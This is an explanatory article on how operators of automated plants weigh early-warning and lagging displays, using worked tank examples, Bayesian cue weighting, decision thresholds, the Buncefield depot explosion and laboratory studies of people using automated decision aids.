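# How human operators weigh early-warning and lagging displays when monitoring automation

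## What are early-warning and lagging displays, and why do operators have both?

People who run power stations, refineries and airliners now do little of the work by hand. They give goals to automatic equipment, watch its displays, and step in when it cannot handle a situation. Engineers call this supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a person interacts with a computer from time to time, receiving feedback from whatever it is connected to and sending commands back.

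Operators get most of their information about the plant from displays, which do not all change at the same time. An early-warning display, such as an alarm on a precursor, a rate of change or a prediction, changes before the outcome the operator cares about. A lagging display changes only after a delay, because the process, the sensor, the calculation or the reporting is slow. Early-warning displays give operators time to act but are often vague or wrong, while lagging displays are usually right but may leave operators with little to do except deal with the consequences.

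### A tank with an automatic valve

In this hypothetical example, a tank receives liquid from a pipeline, and a pump draws it out through a valve. A controller adjusts the valve to hold the level at 2 metres. The operator chose that level and otherwise leaves the controller alone. The tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, and its rim is at 2.6 metres. On an ordinary day, liquid flows in at 60 cubic metres an hour and out at the same rate.

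Now the valve sticks, and soon afterwards the inflow rises to 72. The volume in a tank changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow, as Skogestad derives from the conservation of mass in *Chemical and Energy Process Engineering*. This tank therefore gains 12 cubic metres an hour. Its floor area is 20 square metres, so the level rises 60 centimetres an hour, or 1 centimetre a minute. The flow meters show the mismatch within seconds. After five minutes the level gauge reads 2.05 metres, which an operator could easily mistake for normal fluctuation. After an hour the tank overflows. The shift report records the spill at the end of the eight-hour shift, when everybody already knows about it.

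If the valve had been free to move, it would have opened further and the level would have stayed close to 2 metres. The automation is there to make this correction, but the correction can also hide a fault until the valve cannot open any further. Engineers call this masking.

How useful an early sign is depends on its lead time, the time between the warning and the moment when action comes too late. Suppose that shutting off the inflow by hand takes ten minutes, so the operator must start by minute 50. The flow mismatch then gives very nearly 50 minutes of lead time, while a high-level alarm set at 2.4 metres sounds at minute 40 and gives ten. That alarm is early relative to the spill but late relative to the stuck valve, so "early" and "lagging" only have meaning relative to a specific outcome.

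Lead time also depends on how the plant is run. The company running the Crystal River 3 nuclear plant in Florida once asked for permission to keep more water in its steam generators, where the reactor's heat boils water. *Issue 100 once through steam generator level*, a document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records the resulting concern that a higher starting level would give operators less time to act if too much water began to flow in.

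Operators need the level gauge as well as the faster-reacting flow meters because the flows show how quickly the tank is filling but not how full it is. To work out that an hour remains, the operator has to divide the 60 centimetres of free space by the 1 centimetre a minute, and only the level gauge shows the free space. A predictive display does this calculation and draws the result. Flow meters also drift. If the inflow meter reads 1% low, the error is 0.6 cubic metres an hour, or 3 centimetres of level an hour, and anyone tracking the contents from the flows alone will be 24 centimetres out by the end of the shift. The level gauge doesn't accumulate this error, because it measures the level directly.

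### Where the delay comes from

The first source of lag is the process itself. Skogestad works through a mixing tank that holds 1.2 cubic metres of liquid, with 1 kilogram a second flowing through it. The incoming liquid suddenly jumps from 50 °C to 60 °C. The outlet does not jump, since the new liquid has to mix with 1,200 kilograms of the old. Many processes and instruments that settle at a new value follow, at least roughly, the same curve, which engineers call a first-order lag:

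displayed change = final change × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time since the jump, e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and τ (tau) is the time constant, the time the display takes to show 63% of the change. For this tank τ is 20 minutes. After ten minutes the outlet has warmed by 10 °C × (1 − e^(−10/20)) = 10 °C × 0.393, or about 3.9 °C. An operator who reads 53.9 °C and takes it as the final temperature has missed about 60% of the change. The display takes four time constants, or 80 minutes, to show 98% of the change.

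The formula applies only when the level would eventually settle at a final value. In a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out, the level settles because deeper water drains faster, until outflow matches inflow. With the plug in, the level keeps climbing until it reaches the rim, as it does in the tank with the stuck valve. Skogestad adds that real plants are generally messier than the formula. With several tanks in a row, for instance, the response stays almost flat at first, so the display shows no change for a while.

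The sensor also adds a delay. A temperature probe has to warm up before it can register a rise in temperature, and its reading follows the same curve with its own time constant. Skogestad tested this with a thermocouple and a cup of coffee. The time constant was about 0.3 seconds when the probe went into the coffee and about 7 seconds when it came out into the air, because air carries heat away much less well than liquid. Industrial probes often sit in a protective metal pocket, which adds mass and slows them further. Power Magazine reported tests at a power plant where the time constant, from the command to a spray valve to the measured steam temperature, was about 70 seconds with an old pocket and 16 with a new one. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new pocket's advantage, since the old one was tested at about 100 megawatts and the new one at full load, and both figures include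 the time the valve took to move.

Calculation adds a third delay. Older control rooms had roughly one indicator for each sensor. NRC's *Advanced Information Systems Design*, published in 2000, describes the move to computer displays that combine raw readings into more meaningful information. This information can be somewhat less current than the raw readings. If a computer calculates how fast the tank is filling from two level readings taken five minutes apart, the result is an average over those five minutes and best describes the filling rate two and a half minutes ago.

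Last, averaging and reporting add lag. Levels slosh and flows pulse, so designers smooth the readings to get a steady number. A ten-minute running average of a level that rises 1 centimetre a minute stays about 5 centimetres behind the true level. If the gauge has a one-minute lag of its own, the display runs about 6 centimetres low. University of Alberta's *Response of a Linear System*, a set of course notes, points out that a slow sensor can replace a fast one followed by digital averaging, and that an instrument meant to show the fastest fluctuations needs a time constant no more than a tenth of their period. The shift report is the most extreme case, because it reduces eight hours to a few totals that nobody sees until the eight hours are over.

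### Why the early sign is usually the shakier one

The mixing tank shows the trade-off between lead time and precision. A first-order response is steepest at the start, so in principle one minute of data is enough to forecast the final temperature. After a minute the outlet has warmed by 0.49 °C, about a twentieth of the eventual rise, and an operator who knows the time constant can scale that up to 10 °C. But if the reading flickers by 0.3 °C either way, the forecast rise could be anywhere between 4 °C and 16 °C. With the same flicker at ten minutes, the range narrows to between 9.2 °C and 10.8 °C, though the operator has nine fewer minutes of lead time.

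Automatic controllers have the same difficulty. A standard industrial controller can include a term that responds to how fast the error is changing. According to Skogestad, this term can speed up the response for some processes, but it is so sensitive to measurement noise that it often produces "nervous control", and the most common version of the controller leaves it out.

Even without noise, a precursor may not lead to trouble, because the later steps may never happen. A mismatch between the tank's inflow and outflow may be real, but if the inflow drops back by itself ten minutes later, no spill follows. A high level, on the other hand, is the net result of everything that has already flowed in and out.

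The early instrument may also be less reliable. Nuclear plants usually control the water level in a steam generator by measuring the level itself, the steam flowing out and the feedwater flowing in. *A new approach to controlling the water level of U-tube steam generators* reports that the feedwater signal is so unreliable at low power that operators have to take over by hand, and that many reactor shutdowns happen in those conditions.

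All of this is a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. In a steam generator, for example, the water level is briefly misleading when the turbine suddenly draws more steam, while the early signal, steam flow, is right. The pressure in the vessel falls and the steam bubbles in the water expand, which raises the measured level. Control Global's *Taming the Shrink-Swell Dragon* explains that a controller using level alone would cut the feedwater when the vessel needs more. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, a training text, notes that the steam-flow signal calls for the opposite action and that the swelling is only temporary.

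A lagging display can also be broken. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, was filling with petrol. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. At 03:05 the level display in the control room stopped changing while petrol kept flowing in. Three alarms took their reading from the same gauge, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it was inoperable because its installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol was running out of the roof vents, and the vapour exploded just after six. More than 40 people were injured, and it was luck that nobody died.

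The inflow could have shown hours earlier that the gauge was wrong. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the pumping rate as 550 cubic metres an hour and says the tank should have been full by 05:20. Between 03:05 and 05:20, about 1,200 cubic metres entered the tank without registering on the gauge. If liquid is entering a tank and none is leaving, an unchanging level reading must be false. But the staff were badly placed to make this calculation. The regulators found that they had little control over the rate and timing of deliveries from two of the site's three pipelines, and no easy access to the information they needed to manage incoming fuel precisely. They did have reason to distrust the gauge. According to an account hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, it had stuck at least 14 times, and possibly 19, in the previous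 three months or so.

### What managers mean by "leading" and "lagging"

Safety managers also use the terms "leading" and "lagging" indicators, but they mean something different from early-warning and lagging displays. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells companies to set one of each for every important safeguard. The leading indicator comes from routine checks that key activities are going as intended, and the lagging indicator shows that a desired safety outcome has failed. For the tank, the leading indicator might be the share of level-switch tests that technicians finished on schedule, and the lagging indicator might be the number of alarms that failed in use.

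Figures such as the share of tests done on time describe how well an organisation maintains its safeguards over months or years. They don't show the operator what a tank is doing now, and it can overflow even when every test has been done on time.

Even in process safety, the terms are ambiguous. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) examined the guide's examples and found that an equipment failure during a routine test counts as a leading indicator under one of the guide's definitions and a lagging indicator under another. He thinks the label matters much less than whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A single site can go years without a major accident, so its accident rate is useless as a measure of its safety, but small leaks may be common enough to give a meaningful rate.

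Hopkins also points out that some precursors are too unusual to track as a rate but still deserve action. Before the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, the plant had an unusual cold-temperature incident and did not treat it as the warning it was. Similarly, a control room operator responding to an early-warning display has to judge a single case immediately, without waiting for a rate.

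### Describing how good a warning is

Knowing how a warning has performed over many shifts helps an operator judge a single case. Imagine that the tank has a warning light for a flow mismatch, and that the valve sticks in 10 of 1,000 shifts. The base rate, which is how often the fault occurs regardless of what a display shows, is 1%. The light comes on in 9 of the 10 shifts when the valve sticks, so its hit rate, the share of real faults that trigger a warning, is 90%. It also comes on in 99 of the 990 other shifts, so its false-alarm rate, the share of fault-free cases that trigger a warning, is 10%.

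When the light comes on, the operator wants to know how likely it is that the valve has stuck. This is the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be real. Here, 9 of the 108 warnings were real, or about 8% (one in twelve). Because the fault is so rare, eleven of every twelve warnings can be false even when the light detects nine faults in ten.

Compliance means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance means holding back while it is silent. An operator can show much of one and little of the other, for instance by ignoring the light whenever it comes on but never checking the valve while it is off. Buncefield was a failure of reliance. The control room worked to alarms, as the COMAH Competent Authority puts it, and because the alarms stayed silent, the supervisor had no prompt to look.

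Often a warning and a reading disagree, as when the warning light is on but the level gauge still reads 2.00 metres. Cue weight is how far each piece of evidence moves the operator's judgement, compared with the other evidence present. An operator who checks the gauge and then dismisses the warning has given nearly all the weight to the level, which could not yet have moved.

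## How much weight should each display get?

When an alarm sounds while a gauge still reads normal, the operator has to decide how much to believe each one. Bayes' theorem gives an answer if the operator knows how often the fault occurs and how each display behaves with and without it. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance of a fault with the chance of no fault. For example, a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

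The weight a display deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely its present reading is when there is a fault than when there isn't. The operator turns the base rate into odds and multiplies:

odds of a fault = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the alarm × likelihood ratio of the gauge

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a fault, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, the display's reading is equally likely with or without a fault, so it should get no weight.

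### A sounding alarm and a normal gauge

In the earlier mixing tank example, the outlet temperature follows a change in the incoming liquid with a time constant of 20 minutes. In this hypothetical version, an upstream heater sticks on full power in 1 shift out of 100 and makes the incoming liquid 10 °C hotter. An alarm on the heater goes off in 90% of the shifts when the heater sticks and in 5% of the shifts when it doesn't.

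The alarm's likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. An alarm therefore raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 18/117, or about 15%.

Ten minutes after the alarm, the outlet gauge reads exactly normal. The gauge is noisy, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 3 °C of the true temperature. If the heater stuck when the alarm sounded, the outlet has warmed by only 3.9 °C so far. The gauge would have to be 3.9 °C out to read normal, which is not very unusual for this gauge. If its errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio of an exactly normal reading is

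e^(−m²/2s²)

where m is the rise that a fault would have produced by now and s is the standard deviation. With m = 3.9 and s = 3, the ratio is 0.42. The odds fall from 18 to 99 to about 7.6 to 99, and the probability of a fault from 15% to about 7%.

An operator who forgets the lag expects the full 10 °C. A normal reading would then require a gauge error of more than three standard deviations, so the ratio is 0.004 and the operator puts the probability of a fault at 0.07%, about a hundredth of the correct figure.

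The same mistake can lead an operator to treat evidence for a fault as evidence against it. Suppose the gauge reads 3.9 °C above normal at minute 10, as it would if the heater were stuck. This should raise the operator's probability of a stuck heater from 15% to 30%. But an operator who expects a stuck heater to show a rise of 10 °C will see that 3.9 is closer to 0 than to 10, and will lower the probability to 5%.

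### When is the probability high enough to act?

Whether a 7% chance of a fault justifies stepping in depends on how much harm a missed fault and a needless intervention would each do. Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless intervention, which counts as 1 unit. If p is the probability of a fault, the expected harm is 50 × p for doing nothing and 1 − p for intervening. Intervening therefore does less expected harm whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

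So even if two operators have seen the same two displays and agree about the costs, the one who allows for the lag should intervene at 7%, while the one who forgets it will stand down at 0.07%.

Acting at 7% makes sense when missing a problem is much worse than intervening needlessly, even though about 13 interventions in 14 will be needless. Roulston and Smith make the same calculation for the shepherd boy in *The boy who cried wolf*. Calling out six villagers for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and losing three sheep costs $600. The boy should therefore shout if he thinks there is even a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67% of his shouts had been false alarms. For cars, *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests that an unnoticed collision might be 10 times as bad as a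 false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1 in 11, or 9%.

The costs also determine how the operator should treat the gauge when the alarm is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) analysed how people should respond to warnings that come and go with the hazard, and separated compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (holding off when it is silent). The same calculation for the tank illustrates both. Ten minutes after the heater may have stuck, an operator with no alarm should intervene if the gauge is at least 3.5 °C above normal. If an alarm has sounded, the operator should intervene unless the gauge is more than 3.1 °C *below* normal. If the alarm has stayed silent, the operator should intervene only if the gauge is at least 8.7 °C above normal.

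*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) shows that the size of this shift depends only on how good the alarm is. For the heater alarm, the gauge evidence has to be 171 times stronger after silence than after a warning, however serious a miss is and however noisy the gauge is. Changing how serious the errors are moves both cutoffs together.

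Sometimes the operator should follow the alarm whatever the other display plausibly shows. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control room where a sensor signals that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. With the costs and probabilities in that example, the operator should start cleaning at every alert, even when the operator thinks the container still has milk in it. The operator's only contribution is then to act on the alert.

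### What the second display adds

In signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a display separates faults from normal running. It is the distance between the average reading with a fault and the average reading without one, in standard deviations. The heater alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate correspond to a d′ of 2.9. The gauge's d′ is only 1.3 at minute 10, but it reaches 3.2 after an hour, because by then a stuck heater would have warmed the outlet by 9.5 °C. The gauge should therefore get more weight as time passes.

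Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the maximum an operator can gain by combining a yes-or-no alarm with a separate source of information. If the two have d′ values of a and b, their combined d′ is at most about √(a² + b² − 0.3ab). For the tank, this gives 3.0 at minute 10, hardly better than the alarm alone, and 4.0 after an hour. The gain is largest when the two sources are about equally good.

This best case assumes the right weights. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that with the wrong weights, an operator and an alarm together can do worse than the better of the two alone. The operator who lets the minute-10 gauge overrule the heater alarm makes this mistake by trusting the worse detector over the better one. According to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), experiments suggest that people usually make less than the best possible use of such aids.

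### Displays that share a sensor

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the displays' errors are independent given the system's state. Among shifts with a working heater, a false alarm must not make a wrong gauge reading more or less likely, and the displays' errors must also be independent among shifts with a stuck heater. Displays that share a sensor violate this assumption.

Suppose a second heater alarm, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, sounds along with the first. If its errors are independent of the first alarm's, the odds become 18 × 18 to 99, and the probability of a fault rises from 15% to 77%. If the second alarm repeats the signal from the first one's sensor, it adds no information, so the probability stays at 15%. An operator who treats it as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the probability of a fault.

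Silent alarms can mislead in the same way. At Buncefield, three alarms took their reading from the gauge that had stuck. With the heater alarm's error rates, one silent alarm cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of 9.5, and three independent ones would cut them by a factor of about 860. Three silent alarms that share a gauge justify cutting the odds by a factor of 9.5 at most. Once there is reason to think the gauge has stuck, their silence is no longer evidence against a fault.

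When the displays disagree, a shared sensor can have the opposite effect. Suppose the heater alarm uses the outlet thermometer as one of its inputs. In 4% of shifts, whether or not the heater is stuck, the thermometer has an electrical fault that sets off the alarm and sends the gauge far above normal. The alarm's overall error rates are the same as before, so the thermometer causes four out of five false alarms. But if the alarm sounds and the gauge reads normal, the thermometer can't have caused the alarm. In shifts when the thermometer works, the alarm sounds in about 90% of those with a stuck heater and about 1% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 86, and the probability that the heater is stuck at minute 10 is 27% rather than 7%.

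An operator needs to know which instruments feed which displays, as well as how often each display is wrong. Shared data is generally a disadvantage. Meyer and Kuchar assume independent information in their estimates, and they warn that the real benefits will often be smaller because the operator and the alarm tend to rely on related data. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an operator and an automatic monitor watching partly correlated noisy signals. They found that the alarm setting that best balances hits and false alarms for the monitor alone is not the best setting for the two together. A designer who tunes the alarm without considering how the operator will use it can therefore make the system worse.

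### Acting now or waiting for the gauge

The operator can also wait, since the gauge becomes more informative every minute. The table shows what the tank's operator would gain by waiting. The last column gives the expected loss from deciding at that moment, using the alarm and a single gauge reading, with a needless intervention counted as 1 and a miss as 50. It excludes any harm from the delay.

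| Minutes since the alarm | Rise at the outlet if the heater is stuck | Probability of a fault if the gauge reads normal | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 15% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 3.9 °C | 7% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 6.3 °C | 1.9% | 0.56 |
| 40 | 8.6 °C | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| 60 | 9.5 °C | 0.1% | 0.25 |

Intervening at once has an expected loss of 0.85, because 85% of the alarms are false. Waiting ten minutes reduces this loss by almost nothing, since no likely reading at that point would change the decision. At 20 minutes, a normal reading lowers the probability of a real fault to just below the 2% threshold. The operator can then stand down after about half of the false alarms but will miss about 2% of the real faults. Overall, the expected loss falls by 0.29.

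The operator has to weigh this saving against the lead time lost when the heater really is stuck, which is 15% of the time. Dividing 0.29 by 0.15 gives about 1.9, so waiting 20 minutes is worthwhile only if 20 more minutes of overheating does less damage than about two needless interventions, or 4% of a miss. The operator should intervene at once if the product spoils after a quarter of an hour, but can sensibly wait an hour for the gauge if the product can stand the heat for half a day.

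In *Early Classification of Time Series*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) study a general form of this trade-off for automatic classifiers whose data arrive over time. They add a penalty for a wrong answer to a penalty for delay and look for the moment when the total is lowest. They note that in maintenance, missing a critical condition usually costs much more than a needless repair, and that the penalty for delay may grow exponentially. If it does, a rule that works when each minute of delay adds the same penalty can wait far too long.

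The classifier has to estimate whether waiting will help, because the later data isn't available yet. The rule in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) is to postpone a decision only if, at some later time, the expected fall in the cost of errors outweighs the rise in the cost of delay. It matters to look several steps ahead, because an operator who compared only minute 0 with minute 10 for the tank would see little benefit in waiting and would miss the much larger benefit at minute 40. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) reports that methods that look ahead beat a strong method that doesn't, and that looking ahead accounts for much of their advantage. These tests were on software and don't show that people can make such estimates at a console.

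In earthquake warning, waiting for a better estimate of the shaking can use up most of the time available to take cover. The seismologist Sarah Minson, quoted in Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, recommends weighing the cost of taking action against the cost of the damage it would prevent. According to *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (2019), people who can tolerate false alerts do best to ask for early alerts, by choosing to receive them even when the expected shaking is much weaker than would cause damage.

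An operator may also be able to settle the question quickly by sending someone to look at the heater. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) sets out when such a check is worth its cost, assuming that it always reveals the truth. If right and wrong decisions all carry equal stakes and the check costs half as much as a correct response is worth, the operator should comply when more than 75% of alarms are real, ignore them when fewer than 25% are, and check in between. With the tank's costs, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than 85% of what a needless intervention costs. The lagging gauge can't be relied on to reveal the truth until long after the alarm, and the 0.07% came from wrongly treating an early look at it as a full check.

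### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation needs a base rate, and operators often don't have a good one. If the heater sticks in 1 shift in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the same alarm and normal gauge at minute 10 give a 0.8% probability that it is stuck, and the operator should stand down. A rough estimate may be enough, though. In this example the decision changes at about 1 shift in 380, so the operator only has to know whether the heater sticks more or less often than that.

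If nobody can estimate the base rate of faults even roughly, a designer can set a limit on the false-alarm rate and choose the alarm that catches the most faults within it. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies it to a system that listens for hidden road hazards. A 1% limit on the false-alarm rate produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, because the system makes so many judgements an hour. The hourly figure is rough, since the recordings included only about six minutes of hazard-free driving, but a designer would still do better to set the limit in alarms per hour. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) instead tries different thresholds on records of past cases and keeps the one that would have cost least, which works as long as future cases resemble the past ones.

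New faults are harder to handle because an alarm has no known hit rate for a fault that has never happened. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recommends combining a signal's error rates with a probabilistic risk analysis, in which engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to it. This analysis can supply a base rate for an accident that nobody has seen, but not for a failure that the engineers didn't think of. If the true explanation is missing from those considered, applying Bayes' theorem will still divide all the probability among the others.

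How much a normal reading should count also depends on factors the simple model leaves out. A fault may begin well before the alarm sounds. If a real fault would have started half an hour before the alarm, a normal gauge ten minutes after it would be strong evidence that the alarm was false. If an automatic controller is cooling the tank to keep the outlet steady, the gauge would read normal with or without a stuck heater, so the probability should stay at 15% however long the operator watches.

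The 2% threshold also doesn't account for how one decision affects the next. Meyer and Kuchar leave out the operator's workload, and an operator dealing with one false alarm may be slow to notice a real fault elsewhere. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté‐Cornell, 1986) includes people's memory of past alerts in its model. Warning people sooner gives them more lead time but also produces more false alerts, which can make them less likely to respond to the next one. The best threshold for a single alarm can therefore be too low for a system people must keep trusting for years.

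## How do people combine a warning with the readings they can check?

In a laboratory, researchers can decide exactly how good a warning is, so they know how much weight it deserves and can compare that with the weight people give it. In the usual design, participants see both an automatic aid's output and the underlying data, which might be a number, a picture or a set of gauges.

### Responding to worthless warnings

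In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a task that resembled running a simulated production plant. They had to judge from a continuous display whether a signal was present, and a warning indicator also gave a yes-or-no answer. Meyer varied how valid the warning was, including conditions where it was worthless, and how close it was to the continuous display.

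A worthless warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should get no weight. The students got better at the task with practice and partly adjusted to how good their warning was, but those with worthless warnings still responded to them at the end of the experiment. These warnings were particularly hard to ignore when Meyer integrated them with the continuous display. Students with valid warnings didn't make the best use of them either.

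Responding to a worthless warning modestly reduces accuracy. For example, a hypothetical operator might be right 84% of the time from the display alone, with faults present in half of all cases. If this operator treats a worthless warning as though it were right 75% of the time, accuracy falls to 81%.

Putting a warning beside the reading it concerns makes the two easier to compare, but Meyer's result suggests that it also makes a bad warning harder to discount. The benefits for a good warning are uncertain too. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people judge quickly whether a bar was long or short, over at least 800 trials. Some displays added an automated aid, some a line marking the threshold, and some both. These additions made people better at telling the bars apart, but once the researchers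 took speed into account, people worked less efficiently with the aid than without it. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that the results depended strongly on which display a participant saw first.

### How far short of the best combination do people fall?

Researchers measure how well someone uses an aid by comparing the person's score with the aid to the best score the two could reach together. They calculate that best score from how well the person and the aid each perform alone.

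Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied this in three experiments with 113 people. Each image was a square of random blue and orange dots, about 52% of them in one colour, and participants had to say which colour was in the majority. After practice, they judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer first. They were told that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. After every image, they learned whether they had been right.

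If orange and blue images are equally common, the odds are about 14 to 1 that an aid with 93% accuracy is right. The participant should therefore agree with the aid unless the image itself favours the other colour by more than 14 to 1. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the 2025 paper *Leaving money on the table*, shows how to calculate the score this rule would produce. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone should agree with the aid about 99% of the time when it correctly answers "orange", and overrule it about 38% of the time when it wrongly calls an orange image blue. This person would then be correct about 95% of the time overall (0.93 × 0.99 + 0.07 × 0.38).

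Participants in the three experiments were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always given the aid's answer.

The table compares participants' performance with the aid to the performance of several other ways of using it. The figures combine all three experiments and are in d′, which measures how well someone separates the two cases.

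| Strategy | d′ compared with what participants achieved |
|---|---|
| Weight your own evidence and the aid's graded evidence by their quality | 1.00 higher |
| Give the two equal weight | 0.92 higher |
| Make the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answer | 0.69 higher |
| Always follow the better of the two, usually the aid | 0.29 higher |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 0.11 higher |
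| Toss a coin at every disagreement | 0.27 lower |
| Work alone | 0.54 lower |

Even if the aid had given only yes-or-no answers, it could have raised d′ by 1.23. The participants' d′ rose by 0.54, about 44% of that.

In two of the experiments, the aid displayed a judgement with a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", where a higher number meant the judgement was more likely to be right. Given how Bartlett and McCarley built the aid, 2.14 corresponds to odds of about 600 to 1, and 0.3 to only about 2.5 to 1. A sensible participant would therefore nearly always accept a 2.14 and treat a 0.3 as little more than a hint. The participants seem to have ignored the numbers, since the aid raised their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the experiment without them. Adding points for right answers and deducting them for wrong ones made no clear difference.

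Participants may have used the aid poorly because nobody had told them how to convert the ratings into odds. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether a better format would help. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) lists the formats they tried: raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and descriptions that combined words with spatial position. People still used the aid very inefficiently in every format, including the one that gave the likelihood ratio directly.

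### What were the participants doing?

Two explanations fit the 2017 data about equally well. In the first, people shift their standard of evidence in favour of the aid's answer, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley estimate that the average shift was about half of what it should have been. In terms of odds, participants overruled the aid when the image favoured the other colour by between 3 and 4 to 1, but they should have waited for 14 to 1.

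In the second explanation, people form their own judgment, then defer to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are. This fits the data only if the share ranges across people from almost none to almost all, with no typical value. Bartlett and McCarley find this less plausible and tentatively prefer the first explanation. A better test would vary how clear the images are. If people are shifting their standard, they should overrule the aid mainly when the image looks clear to them, whereas if they defer at random, they should overrule it as often on doubtful images as on clear ones.

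Whichever is right, the poor performance also occurs in tasks that don't use dot images. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficient use of an aid in a security-screening task. In five face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people used an automated recognition system to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They consistently did worse than the system did alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed those data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and again found the teamwork highly inefficient.

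McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people paired with an automated aid were much less efficient than people paired with each other. We can't tell from this comparison whether distrust of machines explains the difference, because two people can also discuss how sure they are, while an aid that shows one answer and a number can't answer questions.

### Do people weight unequal cues too equally?

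An older claim in this field is that people weight cues too equally when the cues differ in reliability, so they trust the poor cue too much and the good one too little. Researchers have reported badly weighted cues since at least the early 1970s. Meyer's students behaved much as the claim predicts. They responded to warnings that deserved no weight and gave too little weight to warnings that deserved a lot.

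Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved performance. Yet people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid, and they became highly inefficient at using the aids as accuracy rose.

Near-optimal use of a poor aid is weak evidence that people judge such aids well, because there is so little to gain or lose. Suppose the same hypothetical person, who is right 84% of the time alone, treats every aid as though it were right 75% of the time, without learning how good each one is. With the 60% aid, this person scores 83%, when the best possible score is 85%. With the 85% aid, the score is 90% against a possible 91%. With the 96% aid, it is 93% against a possible 97%, and simply obeying the aid would give 96%. The same moderate trust in every aid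 would therefore look nearly ideal with a bad aid but fall further below the best possible score with a very good one.

*Leaving money on the table*, the most recent of these studies, varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid, with 127 participants. When the task is hard, a person's own evidence is weak, so the aid deserves relatively more weight. People fell furthest short of the best possible score when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The study attributes this to a failure to rely more on the aid when it was better or the task was harder.

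I would therefore keep half of the older claim.

People adjust too little for differences in reliability, but the 2017 experiments do not fit the stronger claim that they give each cue the same weight. Equal weighting would have beaten the participants by 0.92 in d′ and come within 0.08 of the ideal. It barely reduces sensitivity when two sources are of similar quality.

Equal weights do reduce sensitivity a lot when one source is much worse than the other, and a lagging display is least informative just after a warning. In the mixing tank, the heater alarm has a d′ of 2.9. Two minutes after it sounds, a stuck heater would have warmed the outlet by less than 1 °C, so the gauge's d′ is only about 0.3. If we assume for simplicity that the alarm gives graded evidence, an operator who weights the two equally gets a combined d′ of about 2.3, which is lower than the alarm's alone. After an hour,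 the gauge's d′ is 3.2 and equal weights are nearly optimal.

The tank's operator has to change the gauge's weight from minute to minute, which nobody in these experiments had to do. Most of the tasks present both cues at once or within a second or two of each other, and neither cue is out of date. They therefore test how people weight reliability more directly than how they weight early evidence against late evidence. People who adjust too little for a fixed reliability, even after being told what it is, would probably also struggle with a changing one, but that is an extrapolation.

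### Following the aid without checking

Participants in the dot experiments were always shown the evidence, but operators often have to look for it. Mosier and Skitka (1996) used the term "automation bias" for decisions that rely heavily on a computer's advice instead of thoroughly checking all the available information. One result is a commission error, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation. According to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), this can happen because people don't look for other information or because they discount it once they have it.

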